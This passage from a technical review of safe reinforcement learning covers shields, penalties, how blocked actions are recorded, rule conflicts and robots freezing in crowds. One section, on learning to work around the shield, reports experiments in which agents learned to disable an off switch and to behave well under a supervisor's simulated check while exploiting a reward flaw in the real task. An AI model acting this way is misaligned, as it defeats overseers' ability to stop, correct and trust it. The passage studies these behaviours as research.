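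The designer can set the limit to zero, as *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, does in its "hard" setting. In one of its games, any contact with lava kills the agent and ends the episode. The agent can still step into the lava, so this is not a hard constraint in the sense that a shield is.

The robot also learns to limit only what the cost measures. Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to drive to a goal among stationary obstacles. The cost was the car's speed whenever it was within half a metre of an obstacle. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that used a Lagrange multiplier:

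| | PPO | PPO with a cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 96.25% | 94.5% |
| Collided | 3.75% | 3.5% |
| Average closest distance on successful trips | 0.61 m | 0.67 m |

The car with the cost limit kept slightly further from obstacles, and it sometimes stopped abruptly when it would otherwise have hit something. But it collided almost as often. Both collision rates are possible with as few as 400 test tasks, and with 400 the difference would be a single collision.

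### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest theoretical argument for penalties. It proves that, under certain conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. The designer therefore doesn't have to find an exact value.

The proof builds on the idea of dead ends. Outside the invariant set, a crash is unavoidable, and Massiani and colleagues assume that it comes within T steps. However long the robot delays the crash, the penalty therefore lowers the value of a dead end by at least γᵀ·p. A large enough p makes every dead end worse than every safe state, so the best policy never enters one. Inside the invariant set, a policy that stays there never pays the penalty, so raising p further changes nothing. The threshold is

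p* = [G + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V] / γᵀ

Here G is an upper limit on the discounted reward the robot can collect on the way to a crash, and V is the lowest value of any safe state. The middle term compares r_out, the best reward for a step that ends outside the invariant set, with r_in, the worst reward for a step that ends inside it.

The size of the penalty needed depends most on the time to the crash. Suppose the expression in square brackets equals 10 and γ = 0.9. If a crash always follows within 3 steps, a penalty of 14 is enough. For 10 steps it must be 29, and for 100 steps about 376,000, because discounting shrinks a penalty that far in the future to almost nothing. Massiani and colleagues conclude that designers should penalise the earliest sign of failure. For the delivery robot, this means penalising driving too fast to stop as well as the collision that follows.

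Badly designed rewards also raise the penalty threshold. In one example, a simulated satellite must reach a certain position without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target state, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite received a reward of 1 for being near the right position at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect rewards while speeding towards failure. When the reward instead discouraged high speed and using the thruster, the penalty had to be 136.

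The theorem has conditions that a pavement does not meet:

- The same action in the same state must always have the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to unpredictable surroundings as long as there are states in which the robot can stay safe whatever happens. If there are none, they expect penalties to do harm.
- Rewards must be bounded, and so must the time between entering a dead end and crashing.
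- The designer must want no risk at all. If some risk is acceptable, a penalty may not be able to produce it.

One of their examples illustrates the last condition. The agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or fail and earn a reward. The best policy within the permitted risk is to fail with probability 0.1, but no penalty reliably produces that policy. With a penalty below 10, the agent always fails. With a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, both actions are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer a probability of 0.1 to any other.

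The theorem also describes only the best policy, and the robot still has collisions while learning it. If the short route has a collision risk of 0.01 per trip, the robot has a 37 percent chance of completing its first 100 trips without a collision. Until it collides, it has no evidence against the short route, however large the penalty is. At a risk of 0.001, the first collision takes 1,000 trips on average.

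Neural networks add another problem, because changing the estimate for one state can change the estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a finite penalty is enough with neural networks. But they cite a benchmark in which simple penalties found safe policies and outperformed a specialised algorithm for constrained problems. A penalty is therefore a reasonable choice for training in simulation, where collisions do no harm.

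### Crossroad and the pointmesses

Nikonova and colleagues compared a penalty with their rules in Crossroad, the game with seven cars. For this test, they changed the reward to 1 for crossing the road and 0 otherwise. One agent without rules also received −1 for each collision. It did no better than the agents with rules or the DQN that had neither rules nor a penalty.

The size of the penalty may explain this. Trying to cross is never worse than standing still when there is no penalty, but with this penalty it is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than half of the time. An untrained agent crossing among seven cars probably does not. Nikonova and colleagues tried only one penalty in one game, so a smaller one might have helped. They conclude that removing unsafe actions leads to much more efficient learning than punishing them, which is a broad claim to base on this experiment.

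Hunt and colleagues designed a task in which the reward encourages accidents. The agent collects "pointmesses" for reward and then goes to a goal. If it hits an obstacle, a random number of new pointmesses replace the obstacle. The agent can therefore get more reward by hitting obstacles and cleaning up afterwards, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases because it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up.

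PPO took 3,819 unsafe actions during training, and VSRL, which blocks unsafe actions, took none. Their final rewards were −0.25 and −0.225, so both agents learned the task badly. PPO's low score suggests that it had not learned to profit from hitting obstacles to create new pointmesses, and many of its unsafe actions may have been clumsy mistakes. The result shows that the shield still works when the reward encourages unsafe actions, but it is weak evidence of how strongly such a reward affects an agent's behaviour. Hunt and colleagues did not test an agent with an added penalty for hitting obstacles. Such a penalty would have to exceed the value of the new pointmesses, whereas the blocking rule stays the same however many appear.

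### Six penalties on two maps

Ascari and colleagues ran the most informative test, reported in their paper's appendix, in which they tried six penalties in their simulated city. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by the length of the trip, and a violation ended the episode. All the agents below used the same four options as before. The figures are averages over five training runs, and the returns exclude penalties.

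| Penalty per violation | Large map, return | Large map, violations | Small map with inertia, return | Small map with inertia, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 139.9 | 0.716 | 112.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 144.4 | 0.693 | 110.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 146.9 | 0.681 | 110.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.000 | 139.4 | 0.704 | 104.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 146.7 | 0.702 | 94.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 144.5 | 0.679 | 98.6 |

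On the large map, which has a long detour, no agent with a penalty learned to reach the goal. The same agent without a penalty did, but with many more violations. Even a penalty of 0.1 was apparently enough to deter the agents from setting out. A successful trip was worth about 0.6. Assuming every failed trip ends in a violation, setting out has a positive expected return only if the agent succeeds in more than one in seven attempts. Early in training, it probably succeeds far less often.

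On the small map, all the agents learned the task. The larger penalties reduced violations by up to 16 percent without a clear loss of return. The largest penalty tested was 1.0, equal to the value of reaching the goal, so a larger one might have reduced violations further.

Ascari and colleagues also tried an adjustable multiplier, with three training runs for each setting. These are the results on the large map with a cost limit of zero:

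| Step size of the multiplier | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

The two middle returns are almost exactly two thirds and one third of the first, probably because two of the three runs learned the task with a step size of 0.02 and one of the three did with 0.05, while the others never reached the goal. If so, each run either learned the task with many violations or failed to learn it and had fewer, and the multiplier did not produce a compromise between safety and success.

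Probabilistic option shielding, which makes dangerous manoeuvres less likely, avoided this choice. With a critic that learned during training, it solved the task on the large map with 83 percent fewer violations than the best multiplier setting that also solved it. On the small map, it had 79 percent fewer violations than the agent with the best penalty.

The comparison favours the shield because its rules and sensors gave it information that the penalised agents lacked. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the knowledge that people put into the rules. But this is also a practical reason to use rules, since designers cannot pass on such knowledge through a penalty before the first accident.

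### Using both

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict enforcement when a single violation would be catastrophic. Strict enforcement requires an accurate model, and the designer has to accept some excess caution. The review considers softer methods suitable for exploration in simulation, preferences, and mistakes that the robot can recover from. It advises shaping the reward during training and filtering actions when the robot is in use. A robot that learns on a real street also needs the filter during training.

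The methods combine well because a shield limits which actions the robot can take, while a penalty changes which of those actions it prefers. Hunt and colleagues prove that their shield leaves the expected reward of every safe policy unchanged. A learner that would have found the best policy without the shield therefore finds the best safe policy with it. Strict shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the shield, so a designer can add it to speed up learning without weakening the rules.

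For the delivery robot, a rule should prevent collisions with people, because no delivery is worth a collision and the robot must not learn by causing them. A potential based on the distance to the door can help it find its way sooner. Penalties suit actions that are undesirable but sometimes worthwhile, such as driving through a puddle, making noise at night or passing closer to someone than necessary. If the designer sets one of these penalties too low, the robot may splash someone, but the shield will still prevent a collision.

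## What does the agent learn from a blocked action?

When a shield replaces the delivery robot's action to stop it from hitting a pedestrian, the learner still has to update its estimates. Suppose the robot proposes "up", the shield executes "down" instead, and the reward is −1. The designer must decide whether that reward counts towards "up" or "down". This choice affects how well the robot learns its task and whether it ever stops proposing actions that would hit pedestrians.

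### Four ways to record one step

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways to record a blocked action. The learner can store the executed action, the proposed action, or the proposed action with a penalty. It can also store both the executed action and the penalized proposed action, as separate entries. In every case, the next state and the reward before any penalty are those that followed the executed action.

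A single Q-learning update shows the difference. Suppose the estimates are 5 for "up" and 2 for "down", the reward is −1, the best estimate in the next state is 4, and γ = 0.9. The target is then −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, and the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way there. A penalty of 3 lowers the target for "up" to −0.4.

| Record | New value of "up" | New value of "down" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
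| "down" | 5 | 2.06 | Nikonova and colleagues, Alshiekh and colleagues |
| "up" | 4.76 | 2 | Hunt and colleagues |
| "up" with a penalty | 4.46 | 2 | a 2020 cruise-control shield by Könighofer and colleagues |
| both entries | 4.46 | 2.06 | an option that Alshiekh and colleagues suggest |

Krasowski and colleagues list 17 general methods that replace or adjust unsafe actions. Five record the proposed action, six add a penalty, and two record the executed action. The other four do not fit these categories.

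The records differ more when the same step repeats. If the learner stores only "down", the value of "up" stays at 5 and the robot keeps proposing it. If it stores "up", that value falls towards 2.6, which is also the value of "down", so the learner has no reason to prefer either. With the penalty, the value of "up" falls below 2 after eight such steps, and the robot begins to propose "down" if no other action has a higher value. Unlike the collision penalties discussed earlier, this penalty lets the robot learn before it has hit anyone.

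Hunt and colleagues replace a blocked action with a random permitted one, which avoids most ties without a penalty. Proposing a blocked "up" is worth the average of the permitted actions. If "right", "down" and "stay" are worth 4, 2.6 and 1.8, "up" is worth 2.8, so the learner comes to prefer "right". Hunt and colleagues expect the agent to avoid unsafe proposals because their results vary more, but it would avoid them for their lower average alone.

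### The value of an action that never happens

Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from "down" even though its own policy chose "up". The difficulty is with the update target, which includes the highest estimate in the next state. Standard Q-learning takes this maximum over all actions, including those that the shield would block.

Suppose the robot moves into the cell behind a pedestrian. The shield forbids another "up" there, so the robot never executes it, and a learner that records executed actions never corrects its estimate of that action's value. If the estimate is 10 and the best permitted action is worth 4, the target for moving into the cell is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, when it should be −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. More training does not change the 10, so the robot learns to drive up to pedestrians for a reward it can't collect because the shield blocks the action.

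With a table of values, the designer can avoid this by starting every estimate low. The designer can't control a neural network's estimates this way, since the network may assign "up" a high value when the agent is behind a pedestrian because "up" was a good move on empty streets.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that if a table-based learner records executed actions, and the robot executes every action in every state over and over, the learner's values converge to those of the best policy without a shield. The robot could meet this condition if an overseer sometimes fails to block unsafe actions. A strict shield never lets them run, so the theorem does not apply to the values of blocked actions.

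Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, solve both problems by restricting the maximum to permitted actions:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over the permitted actions a′ only

For the cell behind the pedestrian, this gives the correct target of 2.6. The program needs the set of permitted actions for the next state as well as the current one, but a relational shield can compute the next state's set from the list of nearby objects.

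An example from the paper, adapted to the delivery robot, shows why checking actions only at the moment of choice is not enough. At a junction, the right street leads to a return of 2. The left street leads to a second junction, where a forbidden short cut would give 3 and a permitted detour gives 1. Ordinary Q-learning values the left street at 3, so the robot turns left, finds the short cut blocked and gets 1. With the restricted maximum, the left street is worth 1, so the robot turns right and gets 2.

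Kalweit and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Q-learning with an infinite penalty for unsafe states, using larger versions of this problem. Their method needed 25 percent fewer samples when there was one tempting forbidden path and up to 90 percent fewer when there were ten.

They also trained agents to change lanes in a driving simulation, using the same 500,000 recorded steps for every method. The rules required safe gaps, keeping right where possible and no more than two lane changes in ten seconds. Only the agent with the restricted maximum obeyed all the rules at every step, and it drove close to its desired speed. An agent that applied the rules only when choosing an action never changed lanes in any of its ten training runs. Across 50 settings of the penalty weights, agents trained with penalties either drove fast and broke the rules often or drove slowly and broke them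 rarely.

An agent can also learn directly from rejected actions. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) adds a second loss to the DQN update for actions that the environment rejects. Agents trained this way ran into the constraints less often during training than a standard DQN and reached near-optimal policies sooner.

### Two claims about policy gradients

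Replaced actions cause a different problem for policy-gradient methods, which don't take a maximum over next actions. Hunt and colleagues proved, as mentioned earlier, that an algorithm that converges to the best policy without their shield converges to the best safe policy with it. Yang and colleagues argue that a shield that rejects actions can leave the learner with a poor policy, even when the shield knows exactly which actions are safe. These claims are compatible because they concern different records of the agent's experience.

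The proof by Hunt and colleagues treats the shield as part of the environment. In this new environment, where "up" is forbidden, choosing it has the effect of a random permitted action. The learner records "up" and its outcome as it would for any other action. Any policy in the new environment behaves exactly like a safe policy in the original one that divides the probability of forbidden actions equally among the permitted ones, as RDQ's teacher policy does. Because the shield leaves safe policies unchanged, the best policy in the new environment corresponds to the best safe policy in the original. The theorem preserves whatever guarantee the learning algorithm already has, but adds none for a neural network that might have settled on a poor policy even without the shield.

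Yang and colleagues consider a shield that makes the learner draw again until it draws a permitted action. The learner then records the executed action as if its own policy had produced it. A basic policy-gradient update is

change in parameters ∝ return · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π is the learner's own policy and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. The formula assumes that a came from π, but here it came from the shielded policy π⁺. Yang and colleagues point out that learning from another policy's actions requires that policy to have some chance of taking every action that π might take. The shield gives blocked actions no chance at all. Their remedy is to put π⁺ into the formula in place of π.

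The size of the error is easy to calculate for the grid robot. Suppose its network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. "Up" and "left" are forbidden, and every return is negative because each step has a cost. The last three columns show the average change in each score, before scaling by the learning rate:

| Action | Network's probability | Return if executed | Proposed action, credited to π | Executed action, credited to π | Executed action, credited to π⁺ |
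|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.5 | blocked | −0.03 | +3.25 | 0 |
| left | 0.1 | blocked | −0.01 | +0.65 | 0 |
| right | 0.2 | −6 | +0.12 | −1.70 | +0.25 |
| down | 0.1 | −7 | −0.04 | −1.10 | −0.13 |
| stay | 0.1 | −7 | −0.04 | −1.10 | −0.13 |

The score of "right", the best action, rises with the record of Hunt and colleagues and with the corrected formula of Yang and colleagues. With the mismatch, it falls more than any other action's score, because the robot executes "right" most often and every return is negative. The score of "up" rises because the robot never executes it and so never records a bad return for it. The robot therefore learns to propose "up", which would drive it into the pedestrian.

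In practice the error is often smaller, because many algorithms subtract an estimate of the average return before each update. If that estimate were exactly −6.5 here, the mismatched column would equal the last column. The error therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is, and may be worst early in training, when the estimate is poor.

Hunt and colleagues similarly warn in their appendix that sampling from the permitted part of the agent's policy may interfere with training, because the actions no longer come from the distribution that the agent learned. Yang and colleagues named the yes/no shield in their experiments after VSRL, but it redrew actions in this way, so its poor results in Car Racing aren't evidence against the convergence theorem.

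### Which record works best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to hold its position. They used five learning algorithms with ten runs each and averaged the results. One shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, and another chose the nearest safe action.

Recording the proposed action with a constant penalty gave the highest reward with both shields, even higher than the average for learners without a shield. Recording the executed action helped when the shield chose the nearest safe action but lowered the reward when it chose a random one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the agent's own policy is less likely to have chosen a random replacement. The effect was prominent with PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy. They recommend using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only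 with off-policy algorithms.

The evidence for this advice is narrow because it comes from two stabilisation tasks, where staying near the resting position is both safe and well rewarded. In such tasks, a penalty for proposing unsafe actions also pushes the agent towards its goal. A delivery robot often has to pass close to people to reach a door, so the same penalty could push it away from its goal.

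### When many proposals become one action

With continuous actions, a shield often picks the nearest safe value. In the earlier braking example, the shield reduced any acceleration above 0.53 m/s² to that value. Proposals of 0.6 and 2 m/s² therefore have identical results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The learner has no evidence that 0.6 is closer to a safe action than 2 is.

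The designer can treat the shield as part of the environment, as Hunt and colleagues do, or as the last layer of the policy network. If the shield is part of the environment, aliasing makes the estimated value level off beyond 0.53, so the learner has no gradient to follow back. If it is part of the policy, the learner has to calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action. Beyond 0.53 the executed action doesn't change, so the update is zero.

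Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs give identical updates for some algorithms. These algorithms sample actions from a distribution and estimate the values of states, but not of individual actions. The proof uses the probability of the proposed action in both designs.

The designs do differ for TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state. Markgraf and colleagues tested it on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task with obstacles. With the shield in the policy, some training runs failed to converge. Putting the shield in the environment worked clearly better in every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. They explain that the policy update can vanish exactly when the shield is in the policy, while some slope usually remains when it is in the environment because a learned value estimate is never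 perfectly flat.

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the missing slope. If it equals the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, the penalty is 2.16 for proposing 2 m/s² and about 0.005 for proposing 0.6 m/s². With a suitable penalty of this kind, the shield in the policy matched or beat the shield in the environment with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For A2C, one of the algorithms where the two designs are equivalent, the penalty helped in three tasks but slightly lowered the return in navigation, where the best routes run close to obstacles and an agent that keeps its distance loses reward.

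### Learning to work around the shield

Recording the proposed action makes the shield part of the world the agent learns about, so the agent can learn to avoid places where the shield intervenes. A delivery robot might choose a quieter street, but it might also come to prefer a dark street where the detector misses pedestrians and the shield stays inactive. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent exploited a similar blind spot.

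Langlois and Everitt studied this difference with two grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. They compared Q-learning that learns from the executed actions with an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that get the most reward.

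| | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on executed actions | no | yes |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

Q-learning ignored both kinds of interference, which is desirable for the off switch but not for the whisky. The evolution strategy took both into account. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it proposed before the random change. A designer could therefore record executed actions if the agent should ignore overrides, or proposed actions if it should plan around them.

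In a third environment, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and stopped the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both and was caught. It received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it exposed the flaw.

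### Is the trained agent safe without its shield?

The convergence theorem of Hunt and colleagues applies to the learner and the shield together. Without the shield, the network may still choose forbidden actions, because the best policy in the shielded environment may be unsafe in the original one.

Dangerous states with only one permitted action are a particular problem. If the robot has people on three sides and a wall on the fourth, it may only stay. Every proposal then turns into "stay", even with random replacement, so all five actions earn the same reward. Without a penalty for blocked actions, the robot has no reason to learn to choose "stay" itself.

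The closest evidence on how much an agent depends on its shield is the *intervention rate*, the share of steps in which the shield changes the action. In the quadrotor experiment, Krasowski and colleagues found the lowest rate when the learner recorded the proposed action with a penalty. But an agent with a low rate still proposes some forbidden actions. If a robot proposes ten actions per second and one in a thousand is forbidden, it proposes a forbidden action every 100 seconds on average.

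The rate may also understate the danger of removing the shield, because it is measured only in the states that a shielded agent reaches. Without the shield, one bad action could put the robot on a road or in a crowd, where it has never trained. An agent that rarely sees danger can also forget how to avoid it, as Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent did.

Training without a shield doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, agents trained without one still committed violations after their performance had levelled off. Corsi and colleagues tested a real robot with and without its shield. Their test shows how much the shield contributed during use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training with one.

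A designer who wants the network itself to be safer can directly train it to avoid forbidden actions, as RDQ does with its teacher policy. Yang and colleagues do something similar with their safety loss. Their program calculates the safety of every available action, so the network can learn about dangerous actions without the agent taking them. In their tests, agents trained with both this loss and the shielded policy gradient had fewer violations on average than agents trained with only one.

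None of these methods guarantees that the network will be safe in states it has not encountered. The delivery robot's designers could measure how much it relies on its shield by switching the shield off in simulation and counting collisions, including in runs that start in the crowded places the shielded robot had learned to avoid.

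## What happens when the rules leave no good action?

Suppose the delivery robot must keep one metre away from people and keep off the road. It is on a narrow pavement with the road on its right, a pedestrian walking towards it, and someone waiting at a bus stop on its left. Moving forward or left would hit a person, and moving right would put the robot on the road. If it stops, the pedestrian will pass within 70 centimetres, so all four actions break a rule. In a dense crowd, the rules might permit only standing still, in which case the robot would break no rule but never deliver its parcel.

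### Choosing among forbidden actions

When no action passes the safety test, Nikonova and colleagues' shield picks at random from all the actions. With this shield, the robot at the bus stop would drive into a person half of the time, even though stopping would only bring someone a little too close.

An emergency stop is a better fallback if the robot has kept enough room to brake. Mitsch and colleagues' rule always permits braking, so the robot always has at least one permitted action. But stopping can be unsafe, for example halfway across a road. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that complex, changing surroundings do not always offer a safe default action.

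A designer can also rank the rules and have the robot choose the least serious violation. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes such a system for self-driving cars. Each rule has a score for how badly an outcome violates it. In the simplest case, the program compares outcomes on the top-priority rule and moves to the next rule only if there is a tie.

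With "keep away from people" on top, the robot at the bus stop drives onto the road, because that is the only action that keeps everyone a metre away. It does so even if a lorry is coming. With "keep off the road" on top, it stops, even if the road is empty and the pedestrian is in a wheelchair and can't get past. Splitting each rule by severity gives better results:

1. Do not hit a person.
2. Do not enter the road in front of a vehicle.
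3. Keep one metre away from people.
4. Keep off the road.

| Action | Highest rule broken, empty road | Highest rule broken, vehicle coming |
|---|---|---|
| forward | 1 | 1 |
| left | 1 | 1 |
| right | 4 | 2 |
| stop | 3 | 3 |

The robot now drives round the pedestrian when the road is empty and stops when it is not.

Ranking the rules can't settle every case. Suppose one route passes two people at 70 centimetres each and another passes one person at 50 centimetres, so both break rule 3. The second route is better if the designer adds up the shortfalls in distance (50 centimetres against 60), but the first is better if only the largest shortfall counts (30 against 50).

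Uncertainty is harder to handle, because the list ranks outcomes and the robot has to choose between risks. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a parked van hides a moving car. If every chance that small counted as breaking rule 2, the robot would never leave the pavement, so the designer has to set a threshold as well as a ranking. Someone also has to choose the order of the rules. Censi and colleagues list law, ethics and local culture as sources of conflicting demands, and their rulebooks use a *pre-order*, which can leave two rules unranked relative to each other. If two actions differ only on those rules, the robot needs some other way to choose.

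### Proving that an action always remains

Designers can check for empty action sets before they put a robot into use. A set of rules is *satisfiable* if at least one situation has an action that obeys them all. It is *realizable* if every situation does:

for every observation o and every memory h, some action a obeys all the rules

Here h is the shield's record of recent events, which the shield needs to apply rules about the past. Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee this on a finite grid by solving a game whose solution keeps the robot out of dead ends. Kim and colleagues extended the guarantee to continuous positions and actions.

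Their simulated robot crosses an unknown space using distances measured by lidar. The rules forbid it from turning towards an object that is too close or driving further than the free space ahead. Standing still obeys all the rules, so the shield always allows at least one action. But the robot could still move back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out.

Kim and colleagues therefore added a rule against loops. If the robot is in the same place with the same heading as before, it cannot repeat an action still in its memory. The rule can also forbid standing still, which counts as an action, so a robot surrounded by obstacles might have no allowed action left.

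The risk depends on how many steps the robot remembers and how finely the program divides the actions. With a coarse division, more actions count as repeats. The table shows how many of 500 test episodes reached a state with no permitted action:

| Steps remembered | Action grid size 3 | Action grid size 5 | Action grid size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

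The bottom right setting never failed in 500 test episodes, but the realizability check showed that it could. At 95 percent confidence, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6 percent. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 trips a week would get stuck about six times.

A program that checks rules with memory might never finish, because a formula can refer to an earlier value, which depends on a still earlier one, and so on. Kim and colleagues prove that the program always finishes if the current state and action determine the parts of the next state that appear in the rules. For example, a robot on a line meets this condition if moving by a from position x always takes it to x + a. The program can then test a rule such as "do not return to this region for 20 steps" before the robot moves. The condition fails if the robot's wheels sometimes slip.

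The researchers then tested a realizable setting on five agents, with 500 runs each. These are the results for a fully trained agent and for the same agent without its lidar data:

| Shield | Trained agent, success | Trained agent, collisions | Blind agent, success | Blind agent, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
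| Both, with the closest safe action | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

With the collision rules alone, the blind agent stopped crashing, but 60 percent of its runs ended without reaching the goal. Adding the loop rule raised the share of runs that reached the goal by 7 percentage points, and replacing a forbidden action with the safe one closest to the agent's proposed turn raised it by another 22. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the limited number of lidar beams.

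The check covers every situation, including some that the robot can never reach, so it may reject rules that would work in practice. Finding a replacement action also takes time. A moving robot needs a safe action before the next step, but Kim and colleagues do not guarantee an answer in real time.

### Why a careful robot freezes in a crowd

To hold its speed of 1 m/s, the delivery robot needs 1.35 metres of clearance from every pedestrian. If people are scattered at random with a density of ρ per square metre, a circle of radius r contains ρπr² of them on average and is empty with probability e^(−ρπr²). Ignoring the width of the robot and the people, this gives:

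| People per square metre | Average number within 1.35 m | Chance that nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 6% |
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.3% |

At 0.3 m/s the robot needs only 0.53 metres, which it would have 42 percent of the time in the densest of these crowds, so it could move forward slowly but would keep stopping.

Once the surroundings are complex enough, a robot's planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, even though a usable path typically exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. They argue that it happens because the planner predicts each person's movements as if the robot were not there. People get through crowds by making room for each other, so these predictions leave out the gaps that will open for the robot. Other researchers had tried to solve the problem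 by predicting each person's movements more precisely, which Trautman and Krause argue does not address the cause.

Their model, *interacting Gaussian processes*, predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's. It starts with a probability for each separate path and multiplies the combination by a factor for every pair of movers at every moment:

1 − α · exp(−distance / 2h²)

The number h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. With α = 0.99, a combination in which two movers meet keeps only 1 percent of its weight. A combination in which a pedestrian steps slightly aside keeps most of its weight, so it remains likely in the model. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path and repeats the calculation.

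The cooperative model assumes the same speed limit as passive safety, but it also assumes that people will notice the robot, understand where it is going, and be willing and able to move. Someone on crutches may not be able to step aside in time.

### A robot in a sun hat

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. At first, people hardly noticed the robot when the cafeteria was crowded, but they responded well after the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

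An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe:

| Expects people to make way | Predicts several possible destinations | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 126 | 63% |
| yes | no | 89 | 28% |
| yes | yes | 108 | 19% |

Expecting people to cooperate helped far more than predicting their destinations. The non-cooperative planner tried to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough, so its excessive caution made it both slower and less safe. The researchers acknowledge that the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd. What counted as "unsafe" also depended partly on the operator's judgement.

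A fourth planner worked more like a shield. It chose the fastest forward speed that looked safe for the next half second, and it was always safe. But it stopped moving above 0.55 people per square metre, where the researchers describe a density of 1 as shoulder to shoulder. It could only drive straight ahead, so a robot that can steer might have coped better. Trautman and colleagues also found that a robot that stops completely confuses people, because they can't tell whether it is waiting for them or switched off. When the cooperative robot was blocked, it turned on the spot to look for a way through, which made its intentions clearer.

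### What if people do not make way?

In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measure of how much depends on cooperation. They ran five planners through the same recorded street scenes twice, once with simulated pedestrians who reacted to the robot and once with pedestrians who ignored it and followed their recorded paths.

| Planner | Success, people react | Success, people do not react | Collisions, people do not react |
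|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| Its controller alone | 98% | 76% | 9% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 100% | 55% | 44% |
| ORCA (rule-based) | 77% | 61% | 26% |
| SARL (learned) | 78% | 24% | 71% |

No planner had a collision when the simulated people reacted to the robot, but every planner did when they didn't. A policy that passes a test with cooperative simulated people can therefore still be dangerous. Real crowds fall between these two cases, since most people step aside for a robot they have seen, but Zhu and colleagues note that people may overlook a small robot.

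HiCrowd follows people who are heading the same way, so it depends less on others making room. In 20 trials in a crowded museum, the robot had no collisions and never froze. However, it moved only while a supervisor held its handle, and visitors may have made way for the supervisor.

A robot can also avoid freezing by accepting smaller gaps. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a policy with a penalty for closeness that shrinks as more people surround the robot. With 21 simulated pedestrians in a three-by-three-metre arena, the robot stood still less than 1 percent of the time and reached its goal in nearly every episode. But it did so without hitting anyone in only 86.4 percent of episodes, compared with 74.8 percent for ORCA, which was given everyone's exact position and speed.

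The same trade-off can appear when a space is far from full. In a simulated factory, *EvoPlan* (2026) found no collisions with 10 walking pedestrians. Above about one person per 60 square metres, the planner sometimes had no path that stayed at least 1.2 metres from everyone, so it kept moving with less clearance. With 50 pedestrians, there were about 2.5 collisions per run.

The robot can also make way. In a real outdoor gym where people often blocked its path, the robot in *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) turned aside to let them pass.

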